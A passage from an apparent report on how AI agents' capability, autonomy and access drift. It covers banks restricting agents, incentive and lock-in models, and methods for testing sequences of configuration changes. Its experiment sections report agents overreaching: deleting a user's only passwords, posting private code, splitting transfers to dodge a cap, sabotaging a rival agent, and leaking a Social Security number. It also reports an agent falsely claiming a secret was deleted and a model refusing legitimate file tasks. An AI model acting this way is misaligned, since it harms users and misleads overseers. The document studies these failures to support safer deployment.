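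In Donnat's terms, logging in was practicable but not authorised. A correct password does not show who typed it. One executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell agents that customers had authorised from agents that had gained access without permission. An assessor who read the bank's terms and recorded the gate as closed would have been wrong about any customer who had shared a password.

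Concern about such access led several banks to restrict agents. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed the bank's ban on outside agents. Two days later, the broker Charles Schwab announced that it was blocking agents that tried to log in as clients. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Citigroup and Bank of America took the same position, making four firms within a week. The four firms still let authorised connections read balances. Mills adds that Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents and that most banks allowed read-only access or were moving towards it. Banks already gave similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

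Barring an AI agent from transferring a client's money makes theft harder, but if the agent can trade, the client can still lose money on a bad trade. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a trial in which traders connect one AI model to Schwab through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to tools and data. Schwab controls the login and does not let the model transfer clients' money. Some Schwab clients do trade through language models, and Cohen quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying that this is growing. Schwab limits its connection to Anthropic's service for financial advisers to read-only access.

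The scale of the problem is hard to judge. Axios does not report how many accounts were affected, and Morgan Stanley denied seeing rogue agents on its platforms. Wurster said that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. That is very few for a firm with $13.33 trillion of client assets, but the figure covers only the attempts Schwab recognised.

The banks may not keep these restrictions for long. In 2025 JPMorgan had a similar dispute with Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to bank accounts. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan found only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions, and that the dispute ended with an agreement for paid access. Bank of America is now writing liability rules with agent developers, and those rules could become the basis for wider access.

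Some banks have made customers responsible for what agents do. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citibank changed its terms in November to treat everything an agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even after a hack. US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transactions, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, warns that the limit may not apply when agents are involved. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer-protection law and perhaps lead to litigation. Until courts rule, banks and customers can't be sure who will bear a loss. The new terms also don't prevent agents from making mistaken payments.

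### Why no single institution controls total openness

In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how individual choices can produce a collective result that nobody wanted. In his best-known example, people who merely prefer not to be greatly outnumbered by another group can end up in sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Donnat applies this reasoning to access gates. Each bank can decide how agents use its own accounts, but agents' total access also depends on other banks, online shops, payment companies and regulators.

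An agent blocked at one gate may also find another route. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchain payments that would let agents pay without a person opening a bank account for them. If such payments became common, agents could still pay even if every bank agreed to block them.

A simple calculation illustrates a bank's incentive. Suppose opening payments to agents would bring in or retain business worth g, and would cause expected losses L, of which the bank would bear a share s. The bank profits from opening when:

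g > s × L

| Situation | Business gained or retained (g) | Total expected loss (L) | Bank's share of loss (s) | Loss borne by the bank | Does opening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank bears half the loss | $4 million | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | No |
| New terms move more of the loss to customers | $4 million | $10 million | 20% | $2 million | Yes |
| Rivals open first and start attracting customers | $6 million | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | Yes |

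Based on these invented figures, the November terms might make banks more willing to open payments later. The expected loss is $10 million in every row. New terms or a rival's decision can make opening payments profitable for the bank without making the agents any safer.

In October these incentives probably favoured caution. Wurster said that few clients seemed interested in giving agents their passwords, so Schwab had little business to gain. 金融界 reports that he also objected that it was unclear who would be liable. But investors seem to expect stronger competition, since Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the consultant Daniela Hawkins warns that customers may start opening their agent instead of their bank's app. A bank worried about this might open payments to agents sooner than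 it otherwise would.

Competition can also loosen access gates and increase autonomy at the same time. An agent that works without approval is more useful if it can pay for things, and a bank account for agents is more attractive if its owner doesn't have to approve every payment. If a travel agency lets its agent choose hotels without review, it has a reason to want a bank that lets the agent pay. Once a bank offers this, other agencies have a reason to drop their own reviews to book as quickly. Donnat calls this competitive pressure a ratchet, because each step seems innocuous and makes it harder for anyone to hold back.

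The ratchet can fail if customers value caution. A bank could attract business by promising never to let an outside agent move money, especially after a well-publicised theft. Donnat does not estimate how strong the pressure is, and the October restrictions show that it can be overcome.

### How early choices can lock in

Even if every institution later wanted tighter gates, earlier choices could make them hard to restore. Donnat bases this concern on W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, people take turns choosing between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Small early differences can then decide which one takes over. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events.

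Suppose firms can connect their agents to banks by sharing passwords or through connections that the banks control. Half the firms are hurried and prefer passwords, while the other half are careful and prefer controlled connections. They arrive in random order, and each chooses once. If p firms already use passwords and c use controlled connections, the methods have these values:

| Type of firm | Value of passwords | Value of a controlled connection |
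|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10 + p | 6 + c |
| Careful | 6 + p | 10 + c |

The p and c terms represent benefits from other users, such as better software and more staff who know the method. At first, every firm follows its own preference. A careful firm switches to passwords when 6 + p is greater than 10 + c, which happens once passwords are five users ahead. After that, every later firm chooses passwords, even if it would have preferred a controlled connection at the start. The same happens in reverse if controlled connections get five ahead.

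With no users at the start, each method has a 50% chance of taking over, which takes 25 firms on average. If the first three firms are hurried, the chance that passwords take over rises to 80%, even though nobody has shown by then that passwords are safer or better. The values also leave out harm to other people, so the winning method could be worse for society.

In the model, delay also makes it more expensive for a regulator to steer firms away from passwords. When passwords are five users ahead, a subsidy worth just over 1 could persuade the next careful firm to use a controlled connection. When 42 firms use passwords and two use controlled connections, passwords are worth 48 to the next careful firm and a controlled connection is worth 12, so the subsidy would have to exceed 36.

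Lock-in depends on each method's benefits continuing to grow as more users adopt it. If only the first four users of each method added value, passwords could never gain more than a four-point lead from their popularity, so careful firms would always choose controlled connections. The model also leaves out the banks' power to block a method. A bank that could reliably recognise agents could end password sharing however popular it was, but US banks were still struggling to recognise them reliably in October 2026.

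Path dependence can also favour the more controlled option. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Turn Open Banking Into an Accountability Test* reports that more than 114 million customer accounts already connect through software interfaces that follow the standards of the Financial Data Exchange, a body of about 200 organisations. The Exchange has begun an initiative on agents that handle financial data. If developers build agents for those interfaces, they may have little reason to support password access as well.

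### Costly to undo, or impossible

Donnat describes agents' access to the economy as revocable in principle, but says some changes become "practically irreversible" once infrastructure and business models depend on them. Firms could still replace a payment standard they had come to depend on, though it might take years and a great deal of money. Changing the rules would not, however, recover money from payments already completed.

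| Change | Who could reverse it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler stops checking payments under €1,000 | The owner, in minutes | Losses from forged invoices already paid |
| A bank opens accounts to agents | The bank, at the cost of lost business and new software | Payments and trades already made |
| Hundreds of firms adopt one payment standard | The firms together, perhaps over years | Contracts and systems that still need the old standard |
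| An agent commits its firm to a binding contract | The firm, if the other side agrees or the law provides a way out | Compensation owed to the other side |
| An agent completes a transfer to a forger | Nobody at the firm alone; a bank may recover some of the money | The money it cannot recover |
| An agent sends customer records to an outsider | Nobody | Copies of the records |

Some actions are reversible only for a while. If the wholesaler's bank held payments to new recipients for two days, the bookkeeper could cancel the payment of a forged invoice on the first day but might be too late on the third. Removing the delay would turn a mistake the firm could easily correct into one it might never fully correct, even though the agent made the same payment.

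Restoring an old limit can also leave a firm worse off than before the limit was loosened. Suppose the start-up's trading agent builds up a $500 million position after the firm and the platform loosen their limits. Management then restores the original $2 million limit, but the firm still holds $498 million more than the limit allows. If the restored limit blocks every order, the agent cannot sell either. Management should probably block new purchases first and allow sales to continue, though selling such a large position quickly could push the price down.

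Two identical configurations can carry different risks because of what happened earlier. To judge whether a firm can safely return to an earlier configuration, an assessor needs to know about its unpaid debts, open trades and contracts as well as its current settings.

### Three plausible trajectories

Autonomy could rise before the gates open. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's customers use agents, and 4,000 of them have turned off approvals for everything their agents do. The bank blocks payments by agents, so the missing approvals haven't lost anyone money yet. When the bank allows these payments, the agents of all 4,000 customers can start spending without review on the same day. But the bank chooses that day, and could start with 100 customers to see what goes wrong.

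If the gates open first, the danger may grow more gradually. Suppose the bank opens payments while all 10,000 customers still approve each one, and 100 customers turn off approvals every week. After 40 weeks, 4,000 agents can again spend without review. No single week's change would look alarming, and the bank might not know that customers had changed their settings. The same could happen at Robinhood, where customers can choose whether to confirm each trade.

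Access could also tighten after an incident, as it did in AISI's test networks after July 2026. This reduces the risk at that gate, but people who still want the service may look for another provider or share a password. Pressure to reopen the gate may return once the incident fades from memory. In October, Schwab was blocking unauthorised agents but still planned to extend its controlled trial to more clients and models in the coming months. If a firm keeps giving its agent more autonomy while a gate is closed, the risk will be higher than before even if the gate reopens on its old terms.

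## What experiments show when capability, autonomy or access changes

Usage data and bank announcements can show that settings are changing, but not how the changes affect an agent's behaviour. Testing that requires changing one setting while holding the others fixed. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this for capability, autonomy or access. Most measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions, not the harm that results. This is still relevant to configuration drift, because once a firm stops checking an agent's work and a bank lets agents make payments, an instruction may be the only limit left.

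### Capability and overreach

The authorisation drift benchmark by Cao and colleagues provides the main evidence that more capable agents overreach more often. They gave 13 models the same 648 tasks, with the same tools and limits, so only the model changed in the main comparison. The full experiment covered 25,207 runs, some with additional planning software.

Each task specifies which data an agent may read, which tools it may use, how much it may do and when it should stop. A program checks the agent's tool calls against a list of violations that the researchers prepared in advance. A language model then judges whether the agent finished the task, without seeing the steps that broke a limit. This produces separate rates for success and overreach, and a rate for runs that finished the task within the agent's permissions.

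| Model | Finished the task | Exceeded its permissions | Finished within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across all 13 models, those that succeeded more often also tended to overreach more, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Ministral-3-14B had the best combined rate, although seven models finished more tasks.

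"Capability" here means success on these particular tasks, so Qwen3.5-4B counts among the most capable models despite its small size. It overreached about as often as a model from the same family roughly 100 times its size. The relationship also nearly disappeared when Cao and colleagues compared individual runs, accounting for model family and subject area. The odds of a violation were only about 2% higher in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones, a difference well within chance. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between model families as much as capability.

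The researchers' task selection probably raised the overreach rates. Two models each tried every candidate task four times, and a task passed the automatic check only if a model took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of the eight runs. Another model revised the tasks that failed, and people reviewed those that still failed after three rounds. One of the two screening models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest overreach rate of all 13 models. The selection may have favored tasks on which it was especially likely to overreach, although the other screening model, Llama-3.3-70B, overreached in only 17% of runs.

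Most of this overreach was avoidable, since 86% of the tasks had at least one successful run without a violation when eight models tried each task up to four times. Of the other 89 tasks, the models finished 35 only by exceeding their permissions and never finished 54.

The tasks themselves warrant some caution. One person audited 20 of them, and only 12 passed all five checks. Six had a flaw in the permitted path, which doesn't necessarily make a task impossible, since one unnecessary step counts as a flaw. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

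Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found no relationship between task completion and overreach. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. In one, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. Four recent models attempted every task in three agent harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort.

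Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. They did so in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task and in about 20% of those in which they did not. Across the 24 combinations of model, harness and effort, how often agents completed the task was uncorrelated with how often they exceeded their authorisation (p = 0.99).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Three of the models Zhang tested completed about 95% of tasks and the fourth completed 83%, whereas success rates on the other benchmark ranged from 27% to 93%. With so little variation, Zhang's experiment was unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed.

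Agents also fail differently in the two benchmarks. In the tasks by Cao and colleagues, the temptations appear in the results of steps the agent has to take anyway, so a model that fails early never encounters most of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest model in Zhang's experiment, often failed by continuing for too long. At high reasoning effort, 22% of its runs reached the limit of 35 steps. In one of these runs, the user had asked for a quarterly target, and the agent searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file without finishing the task. A less capable agent may therefore have more or fewer chances to overreach, depending on how it fails.

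A firm that replaces its agent's model should not take better task performance as a sign that the new model will respect its limits. The two experiments also don't establish that a more capable model will respect them less, because the models they compare differ in training as well as capability.

### Supervision and extra reasoning

Programming products differ in how readily their agents act without asking, which allows a rough comparison of autonomy. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in four products on 500 ordinary tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but agents in three of the four products also deleted the passwords.

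The table shows how often agents did something outside the scope of the request. Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

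OpenHands had the lowest rate with every model. It completed about 75% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work. But the products also differ in their internal tools and the time they had for each task, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from asking before continuing. Researchers would have to switch the approval requirement on and off within one product to measure that.

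Some of the gap also comes from a scoring error. Two people reviewed 50 runs and disputed six of the 25 that the scoring program had marked as overreach. All six involved tasks in which a file might change after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. In a repeat of the experiment, the program flagged 56% to 73% of runs on these tasks in the permissive products and none in OpenHands. But only 15 of the 500 tasks were of this kind, so they account for about two percentage points of the permissive products' rates.

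The principal's written limits are also part of a configuration, and they had a large effect in some tests. On 76 tasks in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the agent could do raised overreach from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the main set of 500 tasks, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, overreach differed by only about three percentage points between explicit limits and none for the two models examined. A firm that tests an agent with carefully written limits may still underestimate how often the agent will overreach when an employee leaves them out.

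*SNARE* (2026) generates tasks designed to bring out the same fault in programming agents, and found it in 19.51% of cases across four products and five models. Zhang's experiment found a similar rate, 19.2%, but its tasks came from known failures, so neither figure shows how often the fault occurs in everyday work.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The A-R Behavioral Space*, compare three settings that they call levels of autonomy. At the first level, the model responds immediately. At the second, it writes a plan first, and at the third, it also reflects on security before acting. They gave four models 100 administrative requests at each level, with the same three tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The table shows how often the model used a tool in four of the combinations.

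| Model and type of request | Responds immediately | Plans first | Plans and reflects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, openly malicious | 43% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, openly malicious | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| Mistral, potentially harmful but for a stated higher purpose | 67% | 87% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, legitimate | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Planning made DeepSeek much less likely to act on malicious requests but made Qwen slightly more likely to do so. Reflection made Llama refuse legitimate work, such as listing the files in a temporary folder. The experiment used 30 requests of each harmful type and ten legitimate ones, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. It also counted any valid tool call as an action, whether or not the call did any harm.

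These levels differ in how much the model reasoned before acting, not in how independently the agent performed its functions. At every level, the agent acted without human approval and had the same tools. A required security reflection is also closer to a safeguard than to greater independence. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a person stops checking the agent's actions.

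Other experiments found that extra reasoning has no consistent effect on overreach. In Zhang's experiment, the overreach rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, but it rose in some combinations and fell in others. Cao and colleagues tried software that separates planning from execution, and the overreach rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within permissions, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the improvement probably came from the model doing less.

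Asking a person looks more promising. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could consult a simulated user, and they did so before finishing in about 32% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

However, the agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. An agent that recognises a limit may be more likely to ask, but also more likely to respect the limit even without asking. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed. Real users refuse less reliably, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

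### Access and the actions an agent considers

Giving a model a tool can reveal behaviour that its written answers don't. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), two older open models handled requests for bank transfers with and without a tool for making them. In both cases, the rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, the model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tool, but made two payments of $1,000 when it had one.

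Across 1,500 evaluations, the violation rate with the tool depended heavily on the model and the wording of the request. When a request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules in 85% of cases and Mistral in 76%. When the request was plain, Llama did so in 63% of cases and Mistral in none. Without the tool, Llama never recommended a violation in writing, while Mistral did in up to 18% of cases for some types of request.

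Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design, because a model without the tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. But the experiment does show that a correct written answer is a poor predictor of what a model will do with access. Similarly, Mythos 5 could recognise an attack as harmful when asked about it and still carry it out.

Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the software blocked forbidden transfers. Llama still attempted them in 82% of the requests that required some arithmetic. A block can therefore prevent losses while the agent keeps attempting forbidden transfers. A firm that records only completed payments may not discover these attempts until its bank lifts the block.

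*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests whether an agent behaves differently when someone points out an action it can already take. In the experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on shared computers before a deadline. Each agent can cancel the other's work, but its written assignment covers only its own release.

The experiment varied whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on beating the other agent, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the prompt stated what interference would achieve. This produced eight conditions, with 52 runs per condition for each of three models. The tasks, tools and permissions stayed the same. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

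| Reward depends on | Interference listed? | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either (four conditions) | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every condition, the agents had the access they needed to interfere. In Donnat's terms, their practicable and authorised actions stayed the same while their actual actions changed. A firm could test an agent 52 times, see no interference and approve it. If the vendor then added a menu listing every available action and its effects, the agent might start interfering without any change in its permissions. Even without the menu, 52 runs with no interference would be compatible with a true interference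 rate of nearly 6%.

The temptation to interfere was unusually strong. A simulation showed that both agents could finish on time without interfering, but the agent that started behind did not complete its own release in any of 1,247 runs. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two conditions where the list omitted interference, so some of its zeros may reflect a failure to respond.

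In a second environment, where agents compete to resolve security incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in nine of ten runs when the prompt listed the action and its effect. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their ten runs each in that condition, or in any of their 100 runs across both environments. Replacing a model can therefore reduce overreach as well as increase it, although Kanchi warns that Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test. When the newer models explained their refusals, they usually mentioned harm or fairness and much less often the limits of their assignment, so they might be less careful about overreach that seems harmless.

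Kanchi varied access in one experiment by adding software that blocked any action on the other agent's incident. Without the block, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. The block reduced both figures to zero. However, an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating the urgency of its own incident, which its assignment allowed it to edit. This happened in three of the 120 blocked runs across three models, but caused no missed deadlines.

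Broad access can also be dangerous when an agent has little autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had email, chat, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it. Another, at a stranger's request, wiped its own email setup to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server.

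The eleven case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual counterexamples, encouraged participants to break the agents and had no comparison group with narrower access. They also describe several attempts that the agents resisted. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study does not show how the same agents would have behaved with more independence.

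### Autonomy and access together

None of these experiments varied autonomy and access together, so they do not directly test Donnat's central claim that increasing both can create a danger that neither increase would create alone. A direct test would need at least four configurations. For example, it could run an invoice agent with and without human approval, and in each case with payments blocked and with payments allowed.

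Kanchi's results show what an interaction looks like in real data, though for different factors. With interference on the list, DeepSeek interfered in none of 52 runs when its reward depended on its own result and the prompt did not state the effect. Changing only the reward raised this to three, and stating only the effect raised it to six. Adding the two increases would predict nine, but with both changes DeepSeek interfered in 48 runs. The interaction is the difference between the actual and predicted figures:

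interaction = 48 − 3 − 6 + 0 = 39 runs

In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, the ranking of models also depended on the product. Of the three models shared by all four products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overreach rate in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so testing in only one of these two products would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

These results make Donnat's claim more plausible, but they cannot show how large the interaction between autonomy and access would be. Part of that interaction needs no experiment, since an agent must be able to send money before it can send money without review. It is still unknown how often an agent that can send money without review would make a harmful payment, and how many of those payments a person would have stopped.

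## How to test a sequence of changes

Testing the invoice agent in four configurations would measure only one interaction between autonomy and access. A real deployment passes through many more configurations, and it matters whether the firm can return to an earlier one. An assessor who wants to approve a year of planned changes therefore has to test the sequence as well as the final configuration.

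### What makes a trajectory safe

Donnat does not define a safe trajectory. A workable definition is that risk stays at or below a stated limit at every step, and that the firm always keeps a workable way back to a configuration it knows to be safe. If sₜ is the situation after step t, R(sₜ) is its risk and L is the limit, then for every step:

R(sₜ) ≤ L, and a workable return exists from sₜ

The situation includes the settings and whatever the agent has left behind, such as debts, contracts and stored memories. A return is workable if the firm can complete it within a time and cost it stated beforehand and keep risk below L throughout, whatever plausible changes other parties make in the meantime.

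The risk limit rules out trajectories that end safely but are dangerous partway through, as when the company installed its email filter six months after its agents gained the permissions to leak customer data. The requirement for a way back rules out configurations that are safe only as long as nobody else changes anything. The assessor also has to choose a measure of risk, such as maximum exposure for a trading agent or expected monthly loss from forgeries for the invoice agent.

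### Reachability and viability

Control engineers have methods for this kind of problem. Reachability analysis finds the states a system can reach from a given start or, run backwards, the states that can lead to failure. The closure calculation for permissions is a simple version that deals with capabilities instead of whole configurations. Viability analysis looks for the states from which good decisions can keep the system out of failure indefinitely. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls this set the viability kernel.

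*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes how a computer can find the kernel when the number of states is finite. The computer starts with the set of all states within the limit. It then removes any state from which no available action guarantees that the next state will also be in the set. Removing one state can leave another without such an action, so the computer repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

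Suppose the trading start-up's risk limit is a maximum exposure of $10 million. The start-up can switch off its own $2 million limit at once, but its software vendor needs two months to rebuild that limit. The platform may raise its own limit from $5 million to $500 million at any time without notice.

| Start-up's limit | Platform's limit | Maximum exposure | Within the risk limit? | In the kernel? |
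|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | $5 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Off | $5 million | $5 million | Yes | No |
| On | $500 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Off | $500 million | $500 million | No | No |

The start-up's exposure is half what it allows itself when its own limit is off and the platform's limit is still $5 million. But the platform could raise its limit before the vendor has rebuilt the start-up's, so this configuration drops out of the kernel. Both configurations with the start-up's limit on stay in the kernel, because the start-up can leave it on. Switching the limit off is therefore the step to refuse, even though the resulting configuration would pass a safety test. If the platform had to give three months' notice, the start-up could restore its limit in time and the configuration would stay in the kernel.

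A configuration outside the kernel may not lead to disaster, since the platform might never raise its limit, but the start-up no longer controls the outcome.

These methods are well established for systems whose states and possible moves engineers can write down. Even for those systems, methods that divide continuous quantities into a grid may classify unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). Rating each of an agent's settings as low, moderate or high produces a very coarse grid, which could miss a danger that begins between moderate and high.

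Applying viability analysis to AI agents is still a proposal. Marín and Chaudhary (*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, 2026) suggest estimating from an agent's behaviour how close it is to a limit, then extending the recent trend in a straight line to predict when the agent will cross that limit. Their automatic controller can only tighten limits or stop the agent. They have written the software but left the empirical tests for later.

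Their proof that the controller always has an acceptable move depends on counting a full stop as an acceptable move. Stopping would not help a start-up with a $500 million position, because switching off the agent leaves the position open with nothing managing it. A viability analysis of economic agents would have to include such commitments in the state.

### A test procedure

The assessor first records the configuration in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The record should cover the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, approval rules, memory, number of copies, state of each gate and harness version. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of one programming harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases solved no more tasks than earlier ones but used nearly twice as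 many tool calls and tokens, the units of text a model processes. Every example of declining quality they documented had passed the project's automated checks. The study did not measure safety, but a firm that recorded only the model's name would have noted no change across the 35 releases.

The next step is to list plausible changes. Product plans show what the firm and its vendors intend to release, and usage logs show which approvals people are already switching off. Draft laws, consultations and notices of new bank terms show which gates may soon change. The list should include who can make each change, how soon they could make it, and whether the firm would hear about it.

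Six independent yes-or-no changes produce 64 configurations, including the current one, and can happen in 720 different orders. Every order passes only through these 64 configurations, so testing them is enough if the order has no lasting effect on the agent. It does have one if the agent stores memories or takes on obligations along the way, and the assessor then has to test the most likely orders separately.

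Without running any tests, the assessor can discard combinations that cannot occur and use closure analysis to reject those that make a forbidden action reachable. The assessor then tests the rest on a fixed set of tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing a set of important cases, including past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, prompts or main documents change.

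Scoring should cover each run as a whole. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule about the overall observation period, which a program that checked one action at a time would miss.

After the last step, the assessor reverses the changes and repeats the tasks. The agent may still behave differently under the old settings if it has kept memories or rules it stored under wider permissions. The assessor also checks for effects that remain outside the agent, such as open orders, unpaid debts, running sub-agents and passwords it has shared. If restoring the settings leaves the firm with a contract it cannot afford, the sequence of changes was not reversible in practice.

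### How many configurations there are

Donnat's eight autonomy functions and six gates make fourteen settings. If each has three levels, there are 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, configurations, before counting the principal's limits. Testing them one after another at an hour each would take 546 years.

Far fewer configurations are within one or two changes of the current one. Each of the 14 settings can move to either of two other levels, so a firm can make 28 single-setting changes from its baseline. There are 91 ways to choose two settings and four ways to change each pair, which gives 364 two-setting changes.

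| Settings changed from the baseline | Choices of settings | Ways to change them | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Two | 91 | 4 | 364 |
| Three | 364 | 8 | 2,912 |

A large firm with an automated test system could test all 392 configurations within two changes of its baseline. If it found them all safe, any dangerous configuration that the tests could detect would be at least three changes away.

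Software testers can search with fewer tests by using a covering design, a list of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two settings. Each test fixes all the settings at once, so it covers many pairs, and a short list can cover them all. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite a result that 15 tests are enough for thirteen three-level settings. Adding a fourteenth setting requires at most six more tests. If it has the same level as the thirteenth in each of the original 15 tests, the only combinations left to cover are the six in which those two settings have different levels.

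Covering designs need fewer tests, but they make failures harder to trace. When an assessor changes two settings and keeps the other twelve at the baseline, a new failure must come from one or both of the changes. A covering design varies nearly every setting from test to test, and most of its configurations are far from the baseline and unlikely to be the firm's next step. Covering designs are therefore better for finding unexpected combinations, while tests near the baseline are better for deciding whether to approve a particular change.

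### Hazards that pairs can miss

The company with customer records, outside email and a shared workspace shows the main weakness of testing pairs. Four tests cover every pair of values for its three yes-or-no permissions:

| Test | Customer records | Outside email | Shared workspace | Can customer data leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
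| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four tests pass, but they don't include the only dangerous configuration, which has all three permissions. Larger designs have the same gap. Three settings with three levels each have 27 combinations, so 15 tests leave at least 12 untested.

A three-way design closes this gap by including every combination of values for any three settings. Fourteen three-level settings have 4.8 million possible combinations, but a three-way design takes only 45 tests, according to Hiess and Kampel. A four-way design would need at least 81 tests, because any four of those settings have 81 combinations.

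The number of settings to test in combination depends on how many a failure usually involves. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, guidance from the US standards agency, reports that most software failures are caused by one or two factors, and progressively fewer by three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six, and considers four-way to six-way coverage strong assurance. This pattern comes from conventional software, however, and may not hold for agents. Conventional software also tends to fail whenever the trigger is present, while an agent might fail in one run out of a hundred under the same conditions, so each of the 45 tests would need many runs.

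The last few pairs take many tests to cover. In *SeqTG* (2026), two common tools used about 40% of their tests on the final 10% of pairs. A firm with a small budget could stop before covering every pair, as long as it first tested the pairs it had most reason to fear, such as high execution autonomy with an open financial gate.

### Comparing every version with the original

A firm might accept any update whose failure rate is no more than 25% worse than the previous version's. Suppose the original agent fails in 0.2% of runs and every update uses the whole allowance. After n updates the failure rate is:

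0.2% × 1.25ⁿ

| Update | Failure rate | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.31% | 25% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.49% | 25% | 144% |
| 7 | 0.95% | 25% | 377% |
| 8 | 1.19% | 25% | 496% |

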